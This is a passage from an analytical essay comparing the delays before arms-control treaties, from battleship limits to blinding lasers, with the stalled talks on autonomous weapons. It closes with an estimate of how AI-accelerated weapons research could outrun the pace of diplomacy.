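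On the other side, the Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. They included military powers such as France and Germany, which had joined the appeal of the 50. Most of the 98 have few or no autonomous weapons, just as most states that accepted the 1907 ban on bombing from balloons had few or none of the weapons it covered.

### What armies have deployed meanwhile

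A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in March 2020, and that they could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets. In Ukraine, both sides use drones whose software steers the last stretch of the flight after an operator picks the target, because jamming often cuts the radio link. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, also mentions the use of autonomous weapons in Sudan and the Middle East.

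People disagree about how widely autonomous weapons have spread. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as already here and "spreading fast". *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that, according to activists, drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but that no army has introduced them widely. Both descriptions may be right, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

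Armies have gone further with AI that helps people choose targets. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that an Israeli program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often took about 20 seconds to approve a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the report is accurate, a rule requiring only human approval would have changed little.

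The United States is also reorganising its forces around such weapons. An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November 2026, which the news site DefenseScoop obtained, sets out plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would unite the military's drone programmes and begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo is dated nine days after the Geneva conference ended. If the command opens by that date, the experts will have used less than half their time.

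### Is a ban premature?

Russia's argument that existing law is enough has some merit. The targeting rules of Additional Protocol I apply whatever weapon an attacker uses, and the protocol also requires its parties to check whether each new weapon is lawful. Most governments reply that these rules were not written for automated targeting. That reply is incomplete, because the rules were not written for today's guided missiles either, and states apply them to those missiles without difficulty.

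The ICRC's version is stronger. The ICRC points out that the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. A commander has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, which is hard without knowing the target. The problem does not arise with a missile that homes in on a ship, because the person who fires it has chosen the ship. It hardly arises with a gun that only shoots down missiles over open sea. It becomes serious when a weapon spends many hours searching a large area where civilians live.

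States also disagree about what existing law requires. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that it already implies human control and judgement, while the United States regards these as useful ways to comply but not as legal requirements. This disagreement weakens the claim that existing law is sufficient, because governments do not agree on whether it requires human control. A treaty could settle the question, but only if the same governments first agreed on an answer.

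Opponents of a ban also expect machines to make fewer mistakes. In submissions for a 2025 UN report on military AI in general, states listed greater accuracy and a lower chance of error than humans among the technology's benefits. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot can hold its fire until it is sure, because it does not have to protect itself, and that it does not take revenge. Captain Crozier defended airships on similar grounds in 1899, but he was not proved right until guided bombs appeared.

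Accuracy in tests may not carry over to a battlefield where the enemy is trying to deceive the weapon. A software error also affects every copy of a weapon, whereas different soldiers make different mistakes. Still, nobody can rule out that some autonomous weapons will eventually harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. This counts against a total ban but much less against the two-level scheme, which would prohibit only weapons that cannot comply with the law and would allow the rest, including accurate ones, under restrictions.

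Supporters of a ban argue that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, and that leaving the choice to it denies the victim's dignity. This argument applies even to a very accurate weapon. Critics answer that a landmine or an artillery shell does not consider its victims either, and that the person killed may care more about the outcome than about who decided. The dignity argument seems weakest for weapons that attack only vehicles or missiles and strongest for those that pick out individual people from sensor data. The ICRC has made a similar distinction in asking for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people.

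### Why the results differ

The consensus rule cannot explain the difference, since it applied in 1995 as well. Any party could have vetoed Protocol IV, and none did.

The two results seem to differ mainly because autonomy is more useful to armies than blinding lasers were. A rifle already did a blinding laser's job better. Autonomy removes the need for a radio link, which an enemy can jam, lets one operator send out many drones, and lets a defence react faster than a person could. A state that gave it up while its enemy kept it might lose battles. Armies that fight under heavy jamming have a particularly strong reason to want it.

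Autonomous weapons are also harder to define. The drafters of the 1995 protocol could separate blinding lasers from rangefinders by what they were designed to do, much as the general purpose criterion does for chemicals. Purpose is little help with autonomous weapons, because they are designed to hit enemy targets, as remote-controlled drones are. People object to the lack of a human decision, which is a matter of degree. The two-level scheme avoids part of this problem by classifying weapons by whether they can comply with the law, though governments would then argue about which ones can.

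Both weapons are hard to monitor, but blinding lasers leave better evidence. An eye doctor can often recognise a laser burn on a retina, and many such injuries in one war would be hard to hide. A drone strike leaves the same crater whether a person or a program picked the target, and a software update can switch a drone from one method to the other. A ban on possessing autonomous weapons would therefore be nearly impossible to verify. A ban on using them would probably depend mainly on the fear of retaliation, like the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

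The events in Geneva suggest that the weapons' usefulness mattered more than problems of definition or verification. Russia objected to the word "negotiate", so better wording on sensors or human control could not have met its objection. The definitions would have been discussed in the negotiations it refused. Definitions would probably still cause trouble if the major powers wanted a treaty.

### Dates and lags

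The starting dates for both weapons are uncertain. The table uses the Royal Navy's lasers of 1982 for blinding lasers, although they were meant to dazzle rather than blind, and the reported attacks in Libya for autonomous weapons.

| Stage | Blinding lasers (Protocol IV) | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | spring 1982 | March 2020 |
| First formal proposal | 1986 | April 2013 |
| Start of serious negotiation | 1994 | none |
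| Adoption | 13 October 1995 | none |
| Entry into force | 30 July 1998 | none |
| Waiting time | about 12 years | 6 years 9 months so far |
| Negotiating time | about 1½ years | none |
| Lag | about 13½ years | open, 6 years 9 months by December 2026 |

The lag for blinding lasers would be negative if counted from their first large-scale use in war, because they were banned before any such use and none has happened since. The lag for autonomous weapons, which is still open, would grow to about 36 years if counted from the Harpy drone and to about 46 if counted from automatic guns on ships.

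The talks that began in 2014 do not count as serious negotiation, because the delegates never had authority to settle a limit. Russia refused to grant that authority in November 2026. The whole lag so far is therefore waiting time, although the first proposal came almost seven years before the attacks in Libya and the forum was already meeting when they happened. Even if the experts finish on time and states then choose a binding protocol, the lag will be almost nine years, and it will end then only if the protocol binds the states that have the weapons.

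## What the cases have in common and what set the length of the delay

Governments have gone almost seven years without a rule on autonomous weapons, which is not long compared with the earlier cases. Ten of the fourteen rules below took effect, and the quickest of those came more than nine years after its starting point. The lag is the waiting time plus the negotiating time, both in years.

| Rule | Introduction | First proposal | Serious negotiation | Signature | Entry into force | Waiting time | Negotiating time | Did the rule hold? |
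|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship limits | 1906 | 1906 | 1921 | 1922 | 1923 | 15.8 | 0.2 | Until it expired in 1936 |
| Ban on using gas | 1915 | 1918 | 1921 | 1925 | state by state | 6.6 | 3.6 | Italy and Iraq broke it |
| Ban on possessing gas | 1915 | 1932 | 1984 | 1993 | 1997 | 69 | 9 | Declared stocks are gone; Syria broke it |
| Ban on bombing from the air | 1911 | 1932 | 1932 | none | none | 20.3 | talks failed | No rule |
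| Rules on bombing targets | 1911 | 1923 | 1974 | 1977 | 1978 | 62.3 | 3.8 | In force, with many breaches; United States outside |
| Ban on nuclear tests except underground | 1945 | 1955 | 1958 | 1963 | 1963 | 13.3 | 4.8 | Yes, among its parties |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1945 | 1958 | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 20.1 | 2.9 | Mostly; four more states built weapons |
| Limits on missile launchers and defences | 1945 | 1964 | 1969 | 1972 | 1972 | 24.3 | 2.5 | Limits on defences lasted until 2002 |
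| Limits on missile warheads (START I) | 1968 | 1970 | 1972 | 1991 | 1994 | 4.3 | 18.7 | Successor limits lapsed in 2026 |
| Ban on land-based MIRVs (START II) | 1968 | 1970 | 1992 | 1993 | never | 23.5 | 1 | Never took effect |
| Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit | 1957 | 1960 | 1966 | 1967 | 1967 | 8.7 | 0.6 | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Limits on anti-satellite weapons | 1959 | 1977 | 1978 | none | none | 18.7 | talks failed | No rule |
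| Ban on blinding lasers | 1982 | 1986 | 1994 | 1995 | 1998 | 12 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | 2020 | 2013 | none | none | none | 6.8 so far | none | No rule |

### Mostly waiting

The ten completed lags range from nine years to almost 78, with five shorter than twenty years and five longer. No single figure describes the lag for arms control as a whole, or even for gas alone, where it is ten years or 78 depending on which rule is counted.

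For every one of the nine weapons except anti-satellite weapons, someone proposed a limit before the weapon was introduced or within five years afterward. Several dates in the table are later than that because governments often began by asking for more than they could get. For example, the Baruch Plan to abolish nuclear weapons came eleven months after the first nuclear test, and the first proposal for a test ban came nine years after the plan.

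Most of the lag was time spent waiting for serious talks to begin. Waiting made up more than 60 per cent of the lag for nine of the ten rules that took effect, and more than 85 per cent for seven. The exception is START I, but waiting would make up about 60 per cent of its lag if its talks were counted from the separate START negotiations of 1982. Once serious talks had begun, seven of the ten rules took less than four years to negotiate.

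This result comes partly from the definition, which counts talks as waiting if they had no authority to settle a limit. But however those years are classified, at least one major power did not want the rule on offer, and the main question is why that lasted so long.

### Weapons that states could spare

Royse's explanation in *Aerial Bombardment*, the 1928 study of the Hague debates on bombing, was that no state in modern history had voluntarily accepted a curb on an effective weapon when doing so put that state at a disadvantage.

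He reasons that domestic law can limit all competing interests because the state stands above them, but nothing stands above states at war. A conference can therefore agree only on limits that deprive no army of anything it values. The early conferences banned soft-nosed bullets, poison and bombs dropped from free balloons, which were of little use, and adopted the Red Cross rules, which helped every army alike. States refused rules that would have weakened them more than their rivals. The United States had a small navy and relied on privateers, armed private ships that captured enemy merchant ships. It would not sign the Declaration of Paris of 1856, which abolished privateering, unless the other powers also protected private property at sea. In 1874 Britain, which had no conscription, abandoned talks in Brussels on irregular troops because it thought the rules favoured the conscript armies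 of the Continent.

Royse read the draft air rules of 1923 in the same way, though he admitted he was guessing at motives. The Dutch, Japanese and Italian delegations wanted the tightest limits on bombing, and all three countries were exposed to it. Japan's industry was concentrated in a few places within range of the Chinese coast, while most of China's cities and factories were beyond the range of aircraft from Japan.

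Most of the later cases fit the pattern that states accept limits on weapons they can do without and refuse limits on weapons they expect to need. The rules on atmospheric tests, orbital bombs and blinding lasers have held best, and in each case states had a good substitute: underground tests, missiles in silos and rifles, respectively. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly bound states that did not have the weapon. The ban on using gas let armies keep their stocks, and the great powers abolished those stocks only when they had other weapons for the same purpose. The rules on bombing targets came after guided bombs and nuclear weapons had made area bombing less valuable. States refused limits on bombers in 1932, on MIRVs in 1970 and on anti-satellite weapons ever since, all weapons they expected to need. Russia's refusal to negotiate on autonomous weapons follows the same pattern.

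Battleships fit Royse's argument less well. They were the main measure of naval power in 1922, and the United States, which could have outbuilt everyone, accepted equality with Britain. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles fits even less well, because under it the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The thesis is testable only if it is about how much the armed forces valued the weapon before their government signed. It then accounts for most of the cases but not for battleships or intermediate-range missiles. One could defend it against these exceptions by arguing that each government also got a limit on its rival, and so was not at a disadvantage overall. But that argument fits almost any treaty, since a government that signs one presumably expects to gain.

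He did allow one outside check, which he called social sanction, meaning the minimum standard of conduct that a society accepts. In 1928 he thought it ruled out skinning prisoners alive but did not yet rule out bombing a military target in a crowded city. The Pentagon's retreat on blinding lasers under public criticism in 1995 looks like an example of this check, as does part of the restraint over gas.

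### What inspectors might see

Royse did not explain why rivals so seldom agree to cut weapons together, although each would like the other to have fewer. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who cut back together could keep the same balance of power for less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the obstacle is inspection, because inspectors who look closely enough to catch cheating also learn things that would be useful in a war. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain the lack of agreements, since a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side look.

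In their model one state may arm in secret while a rival watches it. Each round of secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it does not succeed, the rival detects the attempt with probability *τ*. *G* is what the arming state would gain from success, compared with the punishment for being caught, and *S* is the total that the two sides save by having a deal. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the deal can deter cheating when

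$$(\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda))\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

The left side is the reward a cheat would lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapon appears or because the rival spots the work. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose that *S* is 10, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 0.2. If the weapon is worth 40 to the cheat, the rival must be able to detect at least 62.5 per cent of failed attempts. If it is worth 50, the rival must be able to detect at least 87.5 per cent. Openness also has an upper limit, past which the rival would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up than keep the deal. If that limit is 70 per cent, the two states can agree on the weapon worth 40 but not on the one worth 50. A more useful weapon therefore makes agreement harder in a second way, because a deal on it needs more inspection.

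Coe and Vaynman expect states to make a deal without inspectors when spies and satellites provide enough information, and a deal with inspectors when inspection is both necessary and safe. Otherwise, they expect no deal. They test this on three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Between the world wars the naval powers limited large warships, which take years to build in the open. The British Admiralty thought inspection unnecessary because nobody could hide a battleship. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain opposed inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If inspectors revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", the French might stop believing Britain's promise to help defend them against Germany. This was a further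 motive behind the failure at Geneva, where the public arguments were about airliners and colonial policing. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general form of the airliner problem, in which states want to curb a military technology without losing its civilian uses.

Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that guarded him, which had also hidden the weapons. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

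During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 because it needed inspectors, while a similar limit succeeded in 1972 because satellites could count launchers. In negotiating the 1987 treaty, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The final version relied on more limited inspections and a sensor at a Soviet factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

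The argument also fits the test ban, where negotiators disputed inspections for almost five years, then wrote a treaty without them in ten days. It fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its inspectors visit civilian reactors, where there are few military secrets. It explains much less about rules on use, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the rules on bombing targets and the ban on blinding lasers, because breaches happen in war, often in front of witnesses. Inspection cannot explain the 54 years between the first draft rules on bombing targets and the treaty.

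Two failures are stronger evidence that difficulty with verification does not fully explain the delays. The United States could have monitored a ban on MIRV flight tests in 1970 without inspectors, but the White House insisted on them. Destructive tests of anti-satellite weapons are easy to detect, but still no treaty bans them. In both cases at least one government did not want the limit. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that enforcement matters only once both sides are open to a deal in principle.

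Coe and Vaynman's answer is that even a government that wants superiority should prefer an agreement that gives it the same lead without the expense of a race. But in their model both sides know how an arms race would turn out. In 1970 the two governments disagreed about that, since the White House expected to keep its technical lead and the Soviet Union expected to catch up, as it did within four years. When each side thinks it will do well in a race, there may be no agreement that both prefer to racing.

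The trade-off explains the length of negotiations better than the length of the wait. Of the ten rules that took effect, the three negotiated most quickly, on battleships, orbital weapons and blinding lasers, did not use inspectors. The three that took longest to negotiate, on missile warheads, chemical stocks and nuclear tests, all involved disputes about inspection.

### Shocks

Six of the ten rules that took effect fit reasonably well with what many people assume, that a disaster has to come first. The First World War preceded the limits on battleships and the ban on using gas, and Iraq's gas attacks sped up the talks on abolishing chemical weapons. The test ban came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the treaty on orbital weapons followed the damage that Starfish Prime did to satellites.

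China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, did much to bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The CIA had described China as a country "near the margin of bare subsistence", according to Cameron, so China's success suggested that many other countries could build a bomb too. A committee advising President Johnson feared that if India and Egypt built one, West Germany would follow. The Soviet Union had the same fear. The first American draft of the treaty came ten months after the test.

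No comparable shock led to the other four rules. Three of them are the limits of 1972, START I and the ban on blinding lasers, which governments adopted before anyone had used the lasers on a large scale. The fourth, the rules on bombing targets, came 32 years after the bombing of Tokyo, the deadliest air raid of the Second World War, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 barely addressed the subject. Hiroshima did not lead to a treaty on nuclear weapons, nor did the Chinese anti-satellite test of 2007 lead to one on anti-satellite weapons, although its debris will stay in orbit for decades.

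Some shocks ended or delayed talks that were going well. The loss of a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960 wrecked a nearly finished test ban, the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed the missile talks by more than a year, and the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 stopped SALT II.

Shocks seem to have helped when they showed both rivals the same danger. Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared losing control of the Cuban missile crisis, and both governments feared a world with more nuclear powers. Starfish Prime damaged satellites no matter who owned them. The Second World War seems not to have shown rivals a shared danger in this way, because the countries that had done most of the bombing won, and only the United States had the atomic bomb in 1945.

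In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman proposes a different trigger, political upheaval inside one of the countries. A government that is sure its rival will cheat does not negotiate, but upheaval in the rival country makes it less sure, and a deal with strict monitoring becomes worth the risk. This theory fits the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev and may explain why three of the table's rules date from between July 1991 and January 1993. It does not fit the ban on orbital weapons or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which two fairly settled governments negotiated.

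### Parity

A country has little reason to accept a limit when it is far ahead, and does not want to be locked into its position when it is far behind. The Soviet Union declined President Johnson's proposed freeze on missiles in 1964 and negotiated once it had nearly caught up. Soviet leaders agreed to ceilings on MIRVs in 1974, after they had built their own. Britain failed to interest Germany in naval limits in 1907 for the same reason, and the American atomic monopoly ended whatever chance the Baruch Plan had.

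But governments have also signed treaties while unequal in strength. In 1963 the United States had more than six times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and its defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that the test ban could widen the lead because American engineers were better at underground testing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. The Washington treaty allowed Japan only three-fifths of the American tonnage. Some agreements exist because the winner of a war imposed them on the loser, as Sparta did when it tore down the walls of Athens.

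Near-equality alone does not produce a treaty, either. The United States and the Soviet Union had both shown by 1985 that they could destroy satellites, but they signed no treaty limiting anti-satellite weapons. The United States and Russia have similar numbers of warheads today but no agreed limit on them.

Parity is also hard to measure. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, but the Americans had many more warheads. The two governments could sign partly because each was ahead in something. Parity seems to matter for treaties that set numbers, and much less for bans on testing, use or spread. It explains very little of the delay for anti-satellite and autonomous weapons, because nobody has yet proposed numbers that the main powers would discuss.

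### How far nine weapons can settle the matter

The evidence is thin. Vaynman has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and the table covers ten that took effect. These ten are included because they are famous, so the table over-represents dramatic weapons and long disputes and under-represents, for instance, the many lesser-known agreements on demilitarised zones. It also leaves out weapons that nobody tried to limit. Adding those weapons would lengthen the typical delay, while adding the lesser-known agreements might shorten it.

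The cases are also not independent. The same two governments negotiated most of the nuclear and space rules, often with the same diplomats, and a failure in one set of talks made the others harder. The four explanations overlap as well. The First World War was a shock, but it also removed Germany from the naval race, emptied treasuries and showed armies how little ground gas could win. We cannot determine which of these mattered most by comparing nine weapons.

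Several dates could also be wrong by years, and the starting date for autonomous weapons could be wrong by decades. Most such errors would not affect the broad pattern of long waits and shorter talks, but they would change a ranking of the cases by length of delay.

### Do treaties add anything?

Dodge (2026), a sceptic, argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that arms control comes late because political hostility drives countries to arm, and they can agree on limits only when the hostility has eased and there is less need for them. The foreword quotes the strategist Colin Gray: "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" On this view, treaties between enemies harm the United States, because it obeys them and its opponents cheat. *The Purposes of Arms Control* records a similar doubt about disarmament, that arms industries may grow out of political quarrels, which would then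 have to be settled before countries could disarm.

*Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* (Trachtenberg, 2026) reports that the Soviet Union had about 2,500 strategic nuclear weapons when it signed the 1972 agreements and more than 10,000 by the late 1980s. It also cites a 1991 US Congressional Budget Office calculation that START would only return the two arsenals to their levels of 1982, when the START talks began.

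The sceptics are largely right about timing. Three of the rules in the table came at the end of the Cold War, and one came after a world war had removed the main rival. But hostile governments have also reached agreements. The test ban was signed only ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the missile agreements less than three weeks after Nixon had ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. One of those agreements, the limit on missile defences, lasted thirty years.

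The 1972 agreement did not limit warheads, because the United States wanted to keep its lead in MIRVs. The growth in Soviet warheads that followed shows that countries build the weapons a treaty leaves unlimited, as the naval powers did with cruisers after 1922, but it is not evidence that the Soviet Union would have built fewer warheads without the treaty.

Weapons destroyed under inspection are better evidence against the sceptics. Under the 1987 treaty the two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles, each watched by the other, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of agent under inspection. Trachtenberg himself accepts that the United States cut its nuclear arsenal significantly under treaties, though he complains that Russia modernised while America did not. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews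 three kinds of nuclear agreement and concludes that the parties managed the problems of verification successfully.

Treaties were not the only cause of the reductions. In the autumn of 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty. The Soviet economy was collapsing and large arsenals were expensive, so some of the missiles would probably have been eliminated even without treaties.

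The announcements gave neither side a right to check the other's weapons, so outsiders still have only rough estimates of how many short-range weapons Russia kept. Under START and New START, each side could count the other's deployed strategic warheads at the base. Access to this information depended on political relations. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and American officials have since had to estimate its deployed warheads from satellites and spies.

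## What happens if weapons development speeds up and diplomacy does not

Weapons kept changing while governments waited and negotiated. If AI made weapons research several times faster and diplomacy kept its old pace, weapons would change more during each year of delay than they used to. How much more depends on how far research speeds up, and on whether testing and building weapons speed up too.

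### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, the world will probably make as much technological progress in less than ten years as it would in a century at the recent pace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on research effort, the total thinking that people and AI put into research. Human effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that AI effort grows about 25-fold a year, because companies run their models on about 2.5 times as much computing power each year and the models become about ten times more efficient to run. Growth at that rate is easy to miss while the AI share is small. If AI did a thousandth as much research as people, it would do 2.5 per cent as much a year later, about 60 per cent after two years and almost sixteen times as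 much after three. They expect AI to match human research effort within two decades, and possibly within one.

More effort does not bring progress in proportion. Economists often describe the relation with an equation of this form:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort, *α* is a constant, and the left side is the rate at which technology improves. If *λ* is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much, since some of them duplicate each other's work. If *β* is above 0, each advance makes the next one harder. With both effects included, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need about 600 times as much research effort at the end of the decade as at the start, which means effort would have to nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, companies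 can no longer enlarge their training runs by the time AI matches people, and AI effort then grows only fivefold a year. Effort would still increase ten-million-fold in a decade, enough for more than three hundred years of progress.

The conclusion would therefore hold even if the growth rates were far too high. The assumption that thinking can replace experiments is weaker. Researchers also need laboratories, materials and time to run trials, and extra thinking helps less and less if these do not grow too. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, which is a guess. More thinking would not remove delays from experiments that researchers cannot avoid or speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that researchers with almost unlimited thinking time would design much better experiments, reuse old data and simulate many of the remaining experiments.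 They accept that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than drug development or particle physics.

### The missile crisis in 31 hours

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a tenfold speed-up by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. In this scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev, and Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

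Time to deliberate affected the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. President Kennedy took eight days to choose a blockade over an air strike. If events had moved ten times faster, he would have had about 19 hours. Robert Kennedy, his brother and adviser, later wrote that if the president and his advisers had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

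The danger comes from whatever does not speed up. If everything sped up equally, Kennedy's advisers would think ten times faster, Khrushchev's letters would arrive in minutes, and the same events would happen sooner. But if cables stayed as slow as they were in 1962, a few exchanges of letters could use up all 31 hours of the sped-up crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the century at its normal pace, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

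Institutions also keep to fixed schedules. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration's advisers met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Diplomacy has many similar delays. The parties to the CCW, the Geneva convention that covers blinding lasers, meet once a year, and the Washington battleship treaty took eighteen months to be ratified.

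The leading powers do not seem to be hurrying either. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among companies and one between the United States and China, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the two countries.

### Sensors and submarines

Different parts of the armed forces also change at different speeds. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, sensors would be as advanced as they would have been in 2130 at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, each with a service life of about forty years. One that entered service in about 2040 would retire in about 2080, but before its first patrol it would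 face sensors that its designers had not expected until about fifty years after its retirement.

Missile submarines are the weapons an enemy is least likely to destroy in a surprise attack, which is why the United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on them. A government that thought an enemy could now find its submarines might feel pressure to use its missiles early in a crisis.

The tenfold figure is an assumption, not a forecast. Pruet and colleagues describe a possible route to it in which AI helps to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could be used to make better detectors of the magnetic disturbance a steel hull causes. They report no confirmed breakthrough. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave further reasons for doubt in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is enormous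 and modern submarines are quieter than the noise around them. Navies can also play recordings of submarines through loudspeakers to confuse a search. An attacker would have to find every submarine at once, since a single one may carry up to 200 warheads.

Their objections give reason to think a sudden loss of secrecy is less likely, but the mismatch between the two speeds remains. A navy can add decoys within a few years, while replacing its submarines takes decades.

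### How much progress fits into a lag

If weapons development speeds up and diplomacy does not, the progress weapons make before any rule applies grows by the same factor as the speed-up. The first treaty on nuclear weapons came 18 years after the first test. If weapons technology had advanced ten times faster and diplomats had worked at the same pace, weapons would have made as much progress before the treaty as in 180 years at the old pace. To limit that to the original 18 years' worth, governments would have had to sign the treaty within 1.8 years, by the spring of 1947.

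The same calculation for the ten rules that took effect gives these deadlines, in years:

| Rule | Actual lag | Deadline at ten times the speed | Actual negotiating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship limits | 16 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Ban on using gas | 10.2 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Ban on possessing gas | 77.8 | 7.8 | 9 |
| Rules on bombing targets | 66.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Ban on nuclear tests except underground | 18 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
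| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Limits on missile launchers and defences | 26.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Limits on missile warheads (START I) | 23 | 2.3 | 18.7 |
| Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit | 9.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Ban on blinding lasers | 13.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Negotiations on six of the ten rules took longer than the deadline, though only slightly longer for blinding lasers. Those six would have come too late even if talks had started the day each weapon appeared.

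Faster development would also leave less time to stop a weapon before it is deployed. The United States deployed multiple-warhead missiles 22 months after first testing them. At ten times the speed, that interval would be about two months. The quickest negotiation in the table, the Washington conference of 1921–22, took longer than that, at 86 days.

The effect of faster research on the risk of nuclear war depends on where that risk comes from. If it comes from false alarms and accidents, it depends mostly on how long the weapons stand ready. At a 1 per cent annual risk, the chance of getting through an 18-year lag without nuclear war would then stay at 83 per cent, however fast research goes. If the risk comes instead from new weapons upsetting the balance, one could apply the 1 per cent to each year's worth of progress. With 180 years' worth of progress in the lag, the chance would fall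 to 16 per cent. The replayed century assumes something close to the second case, since it has more than one nuclear close call a year. The truth probably lies between the two, but nobody knows where.

### When only part of the work speeds up

Engineers have to design a weapon, test it, build it and train people to use it, and AI may speed up some of these steps much more than others. Let *p* be the share of the work, measured in time at the old pace, that AI makes *k* times faster. If the steps follow one another, the overall speed-up is

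$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop, five for design and five for testing and production. If AI makes design ten times faster, design takes six months and the whole process takes five and a half years, which is 1.8 times as fast. The table applies the formula, with *k* = 10, to the lag of the test ban and to the interval between the first multiple-warhead test and deployment.

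| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall speed-up | Progress during an 18-year lag | Deadline that keeps the old exposure | Time from first test to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18 years | 18 years | 22 months |
| Half | 1.8 | 33 years | 9.9 years | 12 months |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 95 years | 3.4 years | 4 months |
| All | 10 | 180 years | 1.8 years | 2 months |

As some parts of weapons development speed up, the remaining parts take up a larger share of the total time. If AI did half of the work instantly, a weapon would arrive only twice as fast. For it to arrive ten times as fast, at least 90 per cent of the work would have to speed up, however capable the AI is.

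MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow fields do not hold back average progress, since rapid advances in mathematics and computing could amount to a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. This is a good argument about technology as a whole, but it applies poorly to a single weapon, whose makers must complete every step of development. A submarine detector, for example, must be built as well as designed before it can find a submarine.

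The formula wrongly treats the share *p* as fixed. Better simulation may let engineers skip tests, which would shrink the slow part. American weapons laboratories have maintained their nuclear warheads without a test explosion since 1992, partly by simulation, though they had already tested these old designs. The share also varies widely between weapons. It is close to 100 per cent for a program that breaks into computer networks, which needs no factory, and much lower for a submarine.

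### Which dangers grow

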